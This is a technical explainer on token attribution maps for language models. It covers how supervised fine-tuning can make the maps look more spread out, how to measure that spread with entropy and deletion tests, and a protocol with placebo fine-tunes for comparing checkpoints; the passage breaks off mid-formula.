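# Attribution maps after supervised fine-tuning: why they spread across the context and how to keep them focused

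## What an attribution map shows and what fine-tuning changes

An attribution map estimates how much each word, or piece of a word, in a language model's input contributed to a particular output. Developers use these maps to find the part of a document that an answer depends on, to trace errors and to look for bias. Most deployed language models have undergone supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a pretrained model is trained further to predict example responses to given prompts. SFT can change which words an answer depends on, and therefore the map.

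*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) includes a test item that gives the model a two-sentence paragraph. In the first sentence, a woman returns to her village after a winter storm, thinking about her father's death. The second explains that photosynthesis takes place in the plant's leaves, where chloroplasts capture light. The question is where in the plant photosynthesis mainly happens, and the answer is "leaves". Here are two possible maps of that answer. The scores are invented for illustration and add up to 1 over the paragraph's 28 words.

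| Word | Concentrated map | Spread map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "leaves" | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| "Photosynthesis" | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| "occurs" | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| the other 25 words together | 0.12 | 0.85 |

A reader can find the evidence immediately in the first map. In the second, the village sentence receives about half of the total attribution (0.51 if the other 25 words have equal scores), although it has nothing to do with plants.

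Real methods produce both kinds of result. Pramanik and colleagues ran ten attribution methods on 2,000 paragraphs built this way, and subtracted the irrelevant segment's share of the score from the relevant segment's share. On all four models, the same five methods came out below zero and the other five came out above it. The signs are safer to rely on than the sizes, because the paper reports values up to 5.10, although shares of a total of 1 cannot differ by more than 1. Even a map that spread the score uniformly over the example above would fall below zero, at 13/28 − 15/28, or about −0.07.

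### Tokens, probabilities and attention

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After the photosynthesis question, it might give "leaves" a probability of 0.90 and "roots" 0.02. The probability of a longer response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the response tokens before it. Logarithms turn that product into a sum, which is why most of the formulas below use log-probabilities.

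Inside the model each token starts out as a vector of numbers, its embedding. A transformer, the standard architecture, updates these vectors through a stack of layers. Attention is the step in which one position takes in information from the positions up to and including its own. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position $i$ as

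$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O .$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ transform it, and $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight. For a given $i$, the weights add up to 1. A weight of 0.3 on "leaves" means that the head multiplies the transformed vector from that position by 0.3 before adding it to the sum. By the middle of the network, the vector at that position also carries information from other words, so the label "leaves" only partly describes it.

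### What supervised fine-tuning does

The training data for SFT are pairs: a prompt $x$ and an example response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$. The training program feeds in the whole pair and reads off the probability that the model gave to each response token, given the prompt and the example's own earlier tokens. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, write it, averaged over the dataset, as

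$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. This is a cross-entropy loss whose target puts probability 1 on the example token and 0 on everything else.

Suppose the model gives "leaves" a probability of 0.25 and "roots" 0.40 before training. The loss for this token is −ln 0.25, about 1.39. For each vocabulary token, the gradient of the loss with respect to its raw score (logit) is the predicted probability minus the target probability. That gives 0.25 − 1 = −0.75 for "leaves" and 0.40 − 0 = 0.40 for "roots". A step against the gradient therefore raises the logit of "leaves" and lowers that of "roots". Backpropagation carries these differences back through the layers to compute a gradient for every trainable weight, and the optimiser adjusts each weight slightly. When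 the probability of "leaves" reaches 0.90, the loss is about 0.11.

Prompt tokens usually don't count towards the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the model should learn to produce the response, and that a loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts. This masking only removes prompt tokens as targets. The weights that process the prompt still change, because the response probabilities depend on them. The formula also has no term for where a probability came from. A model that takes "leaves" from the paragraph and a model that recalls it from pretraining have the same loss on that word if they give it the same probability.

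Which weights move depends on the kind of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. For a single weight matrix $W_0$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, that is about 16.8 million numbers. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds on. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) gives the adapted layer as

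$$W_0 x + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A x ,$$

with a scaling constant $\alpha$ and a rank $r$ far below the dimensions of $W_0$. At rank 8 the same matrix needs 65,536 trainable numbers. On GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters and a third of the GPU memory. Training usually starts with $B$ at zero, as *BaLoRA* (2026) explains, so the model is at first exactly the base model, and afterwards the product can go into $W_0$ for good.

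QLoRA trains the same kind of small matrices but stores each frozen weight in 4 bits. Gradients pass through the frozen weights to reach the trainable ones (*QLoRA*, 2023). Rounding to 4 bits changes the model slightly even without training, so comparing a QLoRA model with the unrounded original measures the combined effect of rounding and training.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, applied full fine-tuning to Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, separately on four tasks. The model's internal vectors barely changed direction. Their cosine similarity to the base model's vectors (1 means the same direction) stayed at 0.96 or above in the three layers measured. Chopra then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool trained on the base model that breaks each vector into a few interpretable features. After fine-tuning on 2,000 examples of a logical inference task,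 the similarity of these features to the base model's was 0.87 in an early layer and 0.56 in a late one. Part of that drop may come from the autoencoder, since a feature switches on only above a threshold and a small shift in the vector can switch it on or off. These results describe internal activations and don't show whether the answers came to depend on different input words.

### Scoring the words

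Attribution methods fall into three main families. Below, $f$ is the quantity to explain, usually the logit or log-probability of an output token, and $x_i$ is the embedding of input token $i$.

**Gradients.** A gradient method measures how fast $f$ changes under a tiny change to $x_i$. Ferrando and colleagues list these versions:

- gradient norm: $s_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \rVert$
- gradient times input: $s_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$
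- integrated gradients: $s_i = (x_i - \tilde{x}_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(\tilde{x} + \alpha(x - \tilde{x})\big)\, d\alpha$

The gradient's norm measures sensitivity and has no sign. Its dot product with the embedding roughly estimates contribution, which can be negative. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline input $\tilde{x}$ to the real one.

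Integrated gradients averages slopes because the slope at a single point can badly mislead. Pramanik and colleagues illustrate this with the function log(1 + eᶻ). At z = −10 its slope is about 0.00005, which predicts a change of 0.0007 when z moves to 5. The real change is 5.0. A plain gradient gives almost no score to a word whose effect lies on such a flat stretch. Integrated gradients can detect the effect, but its scores depend heavily on the choice of baseline.

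Gradients take fairly little compute. A single backward pass scores every input token, though integrated gradients needs one for each point on its path. Published timings for a backward pass differ. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, timed one at 0.027 seconds, against 0.069 for the forward pass, with gradients for the model's weights switched off. The timings in Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, imply that a backward pass takes up to about four times as long as a forward one, on a larger model and different hardware. Liu and colleagues also mention that plain gradient maps are often noisy and fail to pick out the relevant features sharply.

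**Ablation.** The direct approach is to take a word out and see what happens to the response $Y$:

$$s_i = \log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X \text{ without } i).$$

If "leaves" has probability 0.90 with the word in the paragraph and 0.30 without it, the score is ln 3, about 1.1. This score measures the effect of actually changing the input, which is how Cohen-Wang and colleagues define influence. But if the paragraph mentioned the leaves twice, removing either mention might change little, and both would score near zero. Ferrando and colleagues add that a text with words removed can be unlike anything in the model's training data, so part of the measured effect may come from the text being unusual.

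The bigger obstacle is the amount of computation. Scoring 28 words one at a time takes 29 forward passes, and a 5,000-word document takes 5,001. A common way to use fewer passes is to remove a random half of the context each time, record the probability, and fit a linear model whose coefficients serve as the scores. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used between 32 and 256 such passes per example.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computes an attribution map with two forward passes and one backward sweep. It scores a fixed response once with the original context and once with every context token replaced by an end-of-sequence marker, then divides the difference in log-probability among the context tokens. The sweep uses the slope between the two runs, rather than the slope at one point as in ordinary backpropagation, so the scores add up to exactly the measured difference. Negative scores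 mark tokens that made the response less likely. When two factors inside the model change at once, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally, but a different rule could give a different map with the same total.

**Attention.** The family of methods that needs the least compute reuses the attention weights the model already computes. The simplest score for word $j$ is its average weight over all heads and layers. Some refinements multiply each weight by the length of the vector it applies to, because a large weight on a tiny vector adds almost nothing. Others chain the weights from layer to layer, which is called attention rollout. These methods need almost no extra compute if the software has stored the weights, but fast implementations often don't store them, and then some recomputation is necessary.

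An attention weight measures how strongly one head mixes in information from a token, not whether that information affects the output. Some tokens, usually the first, attract a lot of attention whatever their meaning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show how much attention can differ from influence on the output. They gave Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, a report of an American football game and asked for the length of Neil Rackers' shortest field goal. The model answered 21 yards and listed all three kicks: 27, 21 and 25. A map fitted to 256 ablations gave high scores to words related to that statement, while averaged attention gave its top score to a seemingly arbitrary token. One head, the fourth in layer 19, did put high weight on the three distances, but two others shown in the paper focused on other tokens.

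The attention weights therefore contained the signal, but averaging across heads obscured it. The paper's method instead learns one coefficient per head by fitting the weighted attention to the measured effects of ablations. Learning the coefficients takes about 64,000 forward passes, once per model. After that, computing a new map takes less than half the time of one forward pass, and the maps are about as accurate as those from many new ablations.

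### One map for a whole response

Each formula above can explain a single output token, but responses have dozens or hundreds. Ablation and DeltaTrace score the whole response at once, as the sum of its token log-probabilities. Attention methods typically average the weights over the response tokens. Many other methods compute one row of scores per response token and add up the rows, keeping only the columns for the prompt.

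Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, object that this last procedure ignores the influence of earlier response tokens on later ones. In a two-token response, for example, the first token might get 0.9 of its score from prompt word P and 0.1 from prompt word Q, while the second gets 0.8 from the first token and 0.2 from Q. P has no direct effect on the second token, but it contributes 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the score through the first token, and Q contributes the other 0.28. To include such indirect contributions for all tokens at once, Walker and Ewetz set negative scores to zero, scale each row to sum to 1 to get a matrix $A$, and compute $A(I - A)^{-1}$, which adds up the paths of every length. In their tests this made maps more faithful by up to 40 percent on average. However, setting negative scores to zero removes words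 that counted against the response from the map.

Adding up rows also affects how spread out a map looks. A three-sentence response that draws each sentence from a different paragraph will have a wide summed map even if every row is narrow. Fine-tuning often changes how long and wordy responses are, so maps of two different responses can differ in spread even when the way the model uses the context has not changed.

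### Faithful maps and plausible maps

A map is faithful if its scores match what the output depends on, as tested by changing the input. It is plausible if it agrees with what people consider relevant. The photosynthesis question shows why one doesn't guarantee the other. Schools teach where photosynthesis happens, so a model may well be able to answer from its weights (its parametric knowledge) without reading the paragraph. If it does, a map that highlights "leaves" is plausible but unfaithful, because a faithful map would give every word in the paragraph a score near zero.

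Pramanik and colleagues tested faithfulness and plausibility separately, and two of the methods ranked differently on each. On one perturbation test with GPT-J, an older open model, integrated gradients did slightly better than another method, ReAgent (1.87 against 1.68). On agreement with the marked evidence in the mixed paragraphs, integrated gradients scored −0.34 and ReAgent scored 3.60. The tests used different datasets, so the comparison isn't clean, but a ranking by plausibility clearly cannot substitute for a ranking by faithfulness. GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked the evidence, and the agreement test used only the marks they shared.

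The word "attribution" can also refer to training data attribution or to citation. Training data attribution looks for the training examples that shaped an output, so it could in principle trace a changed answer to particular fine-tuning examples, whereas an attribution map covers only the text given to the model. A citation points to a source that supports a statement, whether or not the source influenced it.

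### Comparing maps before and after

A map of the fine-tuned model alone cannot show what fine-tuning did, as Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, point out, because the same scores may already have been there in the base model. The minimum is a subtraction, for the same input and the same output:

$$\Delta_i = s_i^{\text{fine-tuned}} - s_i^{\text{base}} .$$

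This difference is the delta-attribution. Ciaperoni and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical medical assistant that has stopped recommending urgent care. Its delta-attribution might show "mild" gaining importance and "chest pain" losing it. They consider subtraction only a first step. A convincing account would also need a control for the drift that any training causes, and an intervention to confirm that the words whose importance changed matter for the changed behaviour. A more basic worry is that popular attribution methods turned out to be insensitive to changes in the model in work cited by Ferrando and colleagues. A delta near zero from such a method would mean very little.

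Suppose fine-tuning changes the map of "leaves" from the first column of the table to the second. The model may now draw on the whole paragraph, in which case the user can no longer check the answer against one sentence and has to expect that an edit to the village story might alter it. Or the model may rely on the same few words as before, but the method no longer finds them, perhaps because the fine-tuned model gives its answer such a high probability that the gradients are close to zero. In that case the map is misleading, and the answer is as well grounded as it was before fine-tuning.

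The table's scores are scaled to add up to 1, which can also hide how small the raw scores are. If the fine-tuned model answers from parametric knowledge, all the raw scores may be tiny, and scaling them up makes noise look like broad reliance on the text. Deleting the second sentence and recomputing the probability of "leaves" would test for this. A large drop would mean that the model still depends on the sentence, regardless of how the map looks.

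## How to tell whether a map has really spread

Real maps from before and after fine-tuning may differ much less than the two maps of the photosynthesis answer, which are easy to tell apart by eye. Comparing maps over hundreds of prompts also requires a number for how spread out each map is.

### Measuring spread

The usual measures start from shares. Take the absolute value of each token's score and divide it by the sum of all the absolute values, so that the $n$ shares $p_i$ add up to 1. Then

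$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i, \qquad \tilde{H} = \frac{H}{\ln n}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = e^{H}.$$

$H$ is the entropy. Dividing it by its largest possible value, $\ln n$, gives the normalised entropy $\tilde{H}$, which runs from 0 (one token has all the attribution) to 1 (all shares are equal). *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to layers instead of tokens, to make models of different depths comparable. The effective number of tokens, $N_{\text{eff}}$, is the number of equal shares that would have the same entropy. The top-$k$ share is the sum of the $k$ largest shares.

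Suppose that, of eight words, one has a share of 0.70, another has 0.20, and the other six have 1/60 each. The first word adds 0.25 to the entropy, the second adds 0.32, and the other six together add 0.41, for a total of 0.98. Since ln 8 is 2.08, the normalised entropy is 0.47, and the effective number of words is about 2.7.

| Map | Normalised entropy | Effective number | Top-2 share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
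| 8 words: 0.70, 0.20, six of 1/60 | 0.47 | 2.7 | 0.90 |
| 8 words, even | 1 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 words: 0.70, 0.20, the other 998 share 0.10 | 0.22 | 4.4 | 0.90 |
| Photosynthesis, concentrated | 0.44 | 4.4 | 0.80 |
| Photosynthesis, spread | 0.997 | 27.7 | 0.11 |

(The photosynthesis rows assume equal scores for the 25 other words.)

In the first row, the six minor words have only a tenth of the score but account for the largest part of the entropy. Entropy is therefore sensitive to faint noise over many words, unlike the top-$k$ share, so both are worth reporting.

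Some studies compute the shares differently. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) measures how concentrated a feature's effect on the vocabulary is, and first puts the scores through a softmax, an exponential function that turns any list of numbers into positive shares. In the eight-word example, this would raise the normalised entropy from 0.47 to 0.98. If all eight scores were ten times as large, the softmax would instead give an entropy of 0.04, even though the scores' proportions would be the same. Entropy computed this way depends on both the spread of the scores and their size, and fine-tuning can change both.

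### What can fake a spread

A longer context can change these measures by itself. In the third row of the table, the two important words have the same attribution as they had among eight words, but normalised entropy falls, which suggests the map is more concentrated, while the effective number rises, which suggests it has spread. The upper limit of raw entropy also grows with the number of visible positions, as *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) points out for attention weights. Dividing by $\ln n$ makes this limit constant, but the example shows that it doesn't make maps of different lengths comparable. It is safer to compare maps of the same input.

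Negative scores are a second problem, because entropy needs shares that aren't negative. Suppose one word scores +1.0, three words score +0.1 and three score −0.1. The first word then holds 0.63 of the absolute total, 0.77 of the positive total and 1.00 of the net total, since the small scores cancel out. If fine-tuning doubles all the small scores, the first word's absolute share drops to 0.45 but its net share stays at 1.00, so whether the map has spread depends on which total is used. The meaning of a negative score also varies between methods. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, by Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), it means that the response would on average have been more probable with some other token in that place.

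Chat models usually receive the user's text wrapped in markers that open and close each turn, and each marker is a token with its own score. If one marker holds 0.9 of the total score and eight words share the rest equally, the normalised entropy is 0.24 with the marker and 1 without it. The first token often draws much of the attention (an "attention sink") and has a similar effect on the entropy of attention weights. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports an average attention entropy of 1.21 for LLaMA-8B with the first token and 2.61 without it.

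Colours can mislead even when the scores are correct. A program that scales each map to its own highest score shades the 0.06 of "leaves" in the spread map as dark as the 0.60 in the concentrated one. *LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales* (2026), a study of building rules, scales its colours per sample, so its shades can't be compared between samples.

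Normalised entropy also depends on the unit counted. For example, a context might have 100 words in ten sentences, with 0.9 of the score spread evenly over the ten words of one sentence and the rest spread evenly over the other 90. The normalised entropy is then 0.62 counted in words and 0.24 counted in sentences. The sentence figure is probably better for a user who wants to find the evidence. When scores are counted in tokens, the tokeniser can also change the result. Shilpika and colleagues gave several small models a prompt with the labels "Passage" and "Question", and found a high score for "Question", a single token, and a lower one for "Passage", which the models split into two tokens.

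Finally, two models usually answer the same prompt in different words, so both should be made to score the same text. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed text in this way. It removes one sentence-like unit at a time and measures the log-probability of the existing text, without having the model generate anything new. It averages that log-probability over the tokens of the explained unit, so that a long sentence doesn't show bigger effects merely because it is long.

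### Deleting words and keeping them

None of these measures shows whether the scores are right. For that, researchers delete words in the order of their scores and record what happens to the output. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, give the standard formula, the area over the perturbation curve:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(x) - f(x \text{ without the first } i \text{ words})\big].$$

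Deleting the highest-scoring words first measures the map's comprehensiveness, which should be large. Deleting the lowest-scoring words first measures its sufficiency, which should be small because the important words remain as long as possible.

These scores work for comparing two methods on one model but not for comparing two models, as Edin and colleagues show with a toy example. One model adds up four inputs with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Another uses weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. In both cases, the weights themselves are the perfectly faithful map. Deleting inputs one by one, starting with the largest weight, lowers the first model's output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For the second model, the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The first model gets the worse score only because it relies on more inputs.

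So if fine-tuning really does spread a model's reliance over more words, its deletion score will fall even if the maps remain perfect, and it would be easy to conclude that the maps had become less faithful. The differences are not small in practice. On one dataset, the best achievable score averaged 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared such scores across models. They recommend measuring spread separately, with entropy, and rescaling the deletion score between the worst and best values possible for that model and input:

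$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}.$$

Both toy models then get 1. Finding the exact limits means trying every order of deletion, and 12 words can already be deleted in about 479 million orders. A beam search, which keeps only the $B$ best partial orders at each step, needs on the order of $B N^2$ forward passes, where $N$ is the number of words or sentences to delete. With $B = 5$, that is 125 million passes for a 5,000-word document deleted word by word, but 8,000 if the document is divided into 40 sentences.

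The density of the map can distort a test as well. Soft deletion tests keep each word with a probability equal to its score, so they use the whole map and not just the ranking. A map with high scores everywhere therefore keeps more of the text, and this alone brings the output closer to the original. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) reports this effect on film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B. A map of random scores kept 80 words on average and got a retention score of 0.132, while DeepLIFT, a gradient-based method, kept 20 words and got 0.087.

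Their solution is to raise all the scores $s_i$ in a map to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every map keeps the same expected fraction $\pi$ of the $m$ words:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi .$$

For the eight-word map above and $\pi = 0.5$, $\alpha$ is about 0.23. The top word stays with probability 0.92, the second with 0.70, and each of the others with 0.40. In an even map, every word stays with probability 0.50. Both maps keep four words on average, so the result depends on which words they keep.

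With this control, the random map came last in retention on both Llama and Mistral, averaged over five datasets. The companion test, which removes the high-scoring words, gave less clear results. In that test, random scores beat three of eight real methods on one model and two on the other. Also, most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the text remained. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the tasks need that much context or whether the maps put the top words in the wrong order.

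Tests that delete words strictly by rank are instead biased against dense maps. Huang and Chan's own attribution method makes dense maps, and they explain its weaker results on these tests by noise, which easily swaps the ranks of words with nearly equal scores. A map that becomes denser after fine-tuning can therefore score higher on a soft test that doesn't control the retained fraction and lower on a ranked test, even if it separates relevant from irrelevant words just as well as before. Controlling the retained fraction removes the soft test's bias, but it does not make two models' scores comparable, because soft scores are also divided by the effect of blanking the whole prompt, which fine-tuning may change.

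### When the deletion itself confuses the model

Like any ablation, these tests can produce text so unusual that this alone changes the output. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often this happens in two versions of Gemma 2B, a small Google model. They had fine-tuned one version with LoRA to classify texts. The other was Google's general instruction-tuned version. For each version, they noted how improbable it found 200 original sentences and set a threshold at the 99th percentile. They then replaced the 10 to 50 percent of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest, and counted how many altered sentences went over the threshold, that is, were out of distribution. With gradient norm as the attribution method, the rates for film-review sentences were:

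| What happens to the important tokens | Task-fine-tuned Gemma | Instruction-tuned Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A token for unknown words replaces them | 0.6% | 97.5% |
| A mask token replaces them | 0.0% | 94.8% |
| The model's attention skips them | 0.1% | 80.9% |
| They disappear from the text | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| Pythia 1.4B, another language model, fills in fluent text | 1.1% | 1.4% |

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh attribute the gap to a loss of general linguistic knowledge, which leaves a model trained hard on one task unable to detect odd text. The threshold may also contribute, because each version has its own. If task training has made the model's probabilities for ordinary sentences erratic, its threshold will be so high that hardly anything exceeds it. Either way, the same replacement disturbs one model much more than the other.

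A difference in sensitivity to odd text can change the map even when two models rely on the same words. Suppose a response depends on one word of eight, and losing that word lowers the log-probability by 1.0. In the more sensitive model, an unknown-word token in any position lowers it by another 0.2. The important word then scores 1.2 and each of the others 0.2, so the important word holds 46 percent of the total. In the less sensitive model it holds 100 percent. If fine-tuning made a model more sensitive to odd text, its map would therefore seem to spread even if the model still relied on the same word. The table compares two related Gemma models rather than one model before and after fine-tuning, but it shows that such differences in sensitivity can be very large.

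Fluent replacements avoid most of the problem. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained editor models to fill the gaps with natural text that pushes the classifier towards another label. A good map should let the editor flip the label with few changes. They tested this on film reviews, with Pythia 1.4B as the editor and changes capped at 50 percent. The task-fine-tuned model needed changes to 33.5 percent of tokens on average when gradient norm chose them, against 44.6 percent when they were chosen at random. For the instruction-tuned model, the figures were 41.4 and 44.8 percent. Gradient norm was clearly informative about the task-fine-tuned model but barely informative about the instruction-tuned one, so subtracting their maps would mix a change in the model with a change in how well the method works.

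Shilpika and colleagues also avoid the hole in the text, by averaging over everything that could stand there. For a response $R$ and the token at position $i$ of a prompt $X$, the score is

$$A_i = \log \frac{P(R \mid X)}{\sum_{v} P(v \mid \text{rest of } X)\, P(R \mid X \text{ with } v \text{ at } i)},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Improbable replacements hardly count. The weights come from the model under test, however, so a base model and its fine-tuned version would average over different replacements. For a before-and-after comparison, it seems better to draw one set of replacements and use it for both.

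### Subtracting one map from the other

The delta-attribution $\Delta_i$, the fine-tuned model's score minus the base model's, gives one signed number per word. Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, propose a set of measures for summarising it. Here $p$ and $q$ are the two maps as absolute shares, $m$ is their average, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $\Delta f$ is the change in the output score:

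| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Magnitude | $\sum_i \lvert\Delta_i\rvert$ | how much the scores moved in total |
| Concentration | top-10 share and entropy of $\lvert\Delta_i\rvert$ | whether a few words account for the change |
| Rank overlap | words in both top tens ÷ words in either | whether the same words lead |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | $\tfrac12 \text{KL}(p\Vert m) + \tfrac12 \text{KL}(q\Vert m)$ | how far the shares moved; 0 if not at all |
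| Conservation error | $\lvert\sum_i \Delta_i - \Delta f\rvert$ | whether the changes add up to the change in output |
| Coupling | correlation of $\sum_i \lvert\Delta_i\rvert$ with $\lvert\Delta f\rvert$ over inputs | whether maps move most where outputs do |

Hemmat and Fatemi tried these on 45 pairs of classical models, such as random forests and support vector machines. Identical models gave differences near zero, as expected. Cosmetic changes, such as a different search algorithm for nearest neighbours, left the top ten features the same. Changing the kernel of a support vector machine gave a coupling of 0.998 on one dataset. The tests did not include language models. The suggested warning levels, such as a divergence above 0.15, come from data with 13 to 64 features, so they don't justify using the same levels for a prompt with thousands of tokens.

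The entropy of $|\Delta_i|$ and the divergence both describe the change between two maps, so neither shows whether the map has spread. If the top two words of the eight-word example swap attribution values, the whole change sits on two words and the divergence is 0.15, but the normalised entropy of the map stays at 0.47. Comparing the entropy of each map shows whether it has spread.

The conservation error can be large even when the attribution method is exact. Suppose the log-probability of an answer is −0.1 with the context and −2.1 without it, so the scores of an exactly additive method sum to 2.0. After fine-tuning, the model has memorised the answer, and the values are −0.1 and −0.3, so the scores sum to 0.2. The output with the context hasn't changed, so $\Delta f$ is 0 and the conservation error is 1.8. This error comes entirely from the change in what the model can answer without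 the context, which may be the most interesting thing the measure can detect in language models.

Hemmat and Fatemi explain the same class for both models, the one the updated model predicts. When they used the old model's prediction instead, the conservation error rose and the coupling fell. They treat this as support for their choice, but it also shows that the choice affects the result, which is a reason to try both.

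### Placebo fine-tunes

A placebo fine-tune estimates the drift that any training causes. It uses the same base model and settings, but its training data lacks the property under study. Ciaperoni and colleagues use two kinds of placebo in their medical-advice experiment. For a model trained on bad advice, one placebo is trained on correct advice, which separates the effect of bad advice from that of medical training in general. Another, trained on creative writing, separates the effect of medical training from that of fine-tuning itself.

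The second design overturned a conclusion about behaviour. The researchers added the words "but it's probably something serious" to 93 descriptions of urgent symptoms. The original Llama 3.1 8B then recommended urgent care significantly more often, while the recommendations of the model trained on bad advice hardly changed. The placebo model, trained on creative writing, showed no significant change either. The difference between the two fine-tuned models was −3.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −12.9 to 7.5. The data therefore don't show that the bad advice had an effect of its own, though the interval is wide enough that it may have had one.

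The same logic carries over to maps. Subtracting the placebo's delta-attribution from that of the real fine-tune gives

$$(s_i^{\text{fine-tuned}} - s_i^{\text{base}}) - (s_i^{\text{placebo}} - s_i^{\text{base}}) = s_i^{\text{fine-tuned}} - s_i^{\text{placebo}} .$$

The base model is still needed to show that the map changed, but connecting that change with the training data requires comparing the two fine-tuned models.

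### A protocol for comparing two checkpoints

1. **Same inputs.** Give both checkpoints identical token sequences. Keep the chat markers if the fine-tuned model needs them (Huang and Chan warn that Llama may otherwise not answer in the required format), but leave them out of the shares and report separately how much they held.
2. **Same target text.** Take one response from the base model and one from the fine-tuned model, and have both checkpoints score both.
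3. **Two attribution methods.** Choose them from different families, for example a gradient method and ablation with fluent replacements. Use the same baselines and the same replacement texts for both checkpoints.
4. **Several measures.** Report normalised entropy, effective number and top-$k$ share, for words and for sentences, along with the raw total before scaling. State what happened to negative scores.
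5. **Several seeds.** Repeat the fine-tuning at least three times, and check that comparing a checkpoint with itself gives zero.
6. **A placebo.** Train it with the same settings, the same number of steps and responses of similar length, also with several seeds.
7. **An ablation check.** Replace the supposed evidence and, separately, everything else, and record how far the log-probability of the target text falls in each checkpoint.

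The last step decides between explanations that look the same on the map. Suppose the normalised entropy has gone up after fine-tuning:

| Result of the checks | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Replacing the other text now matters much more than before | The model's reliance has really spread |
| Replacing the evidence matters as much as before, and the rest still hardly matters | The method has become noisier |
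| Replacing either hardly matters any more | The model answers from parametric knowledge, and scaling has magnified noise |
| The placebo's entropy went up by as much | Fine-tuning in general did it, not this dataset |
| Only one of the two methods shows the rise | No conclusion until a deletion test shows which method to trust |

Ablating whole sentences keeps the computation manageable. With one base model, three fine-tuned versions, three placebos, two target texts and a context of 40 sentences, ablation takes 7 × 2 × 41 = 574 forward passes per prompt, or 57,400 for a hundred prompts. Training the six extra models will usually take more compute than this.

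## What happens to the maps when a model is instruction-tuned or specialised

The studies that come closest to a before-and-after comparison each meet only part of this protocol. Two studies from 2023 compare a base model with instruction-tuned versions, which are fine-tuned on many kinds of instructions. A 2026 experiment tracks a model as it trains on one narrow subject. The studies also use different measures, so a higher score can mean a more concentrated map in one study and a more spread-out map in another.

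### Instruction words and importance density

*From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compared LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, with Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Both models answered prompts from the test sets Self-Instruct (252 prompts), LIMA (300) and MT-Bench (80). The researchers marked the instruction sentences in each prompt and computed a gradient-based map of each response.

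The method starts from ablation. The importance $I_{n,m}$ of prompt token $n$ for response token $m$ is the drop in the response token's probability when the prompt token is missing, and gradient times input serves as a quick estimate of it. Raw values are hard to compare across response tokens, because models give common function words higher probabilities than rare, meaningful ones. So Wu and colleagues rescale the scores for each response token by the highest score any prompt token has for it:

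$$\tilde S_{n,m} = \left\lceil \frac{L \, I_{n,m}}{\max_{n'} I_{n',m}} \right\rceil, \qquad S_{n,m} = \begin{cases} \tilde S_{n,m} & \text{if } \tilde S_{n,m} > b \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The brackets mean rounding up. With the values used for the main results, $L = 10$ and $b = 7$, a prompt token counts for a response token only if its importance is more than 70 percent of the top prompt token's. The importance density of a prompt token then combines its scores for all $M$ response tokens, with $p = 4$:

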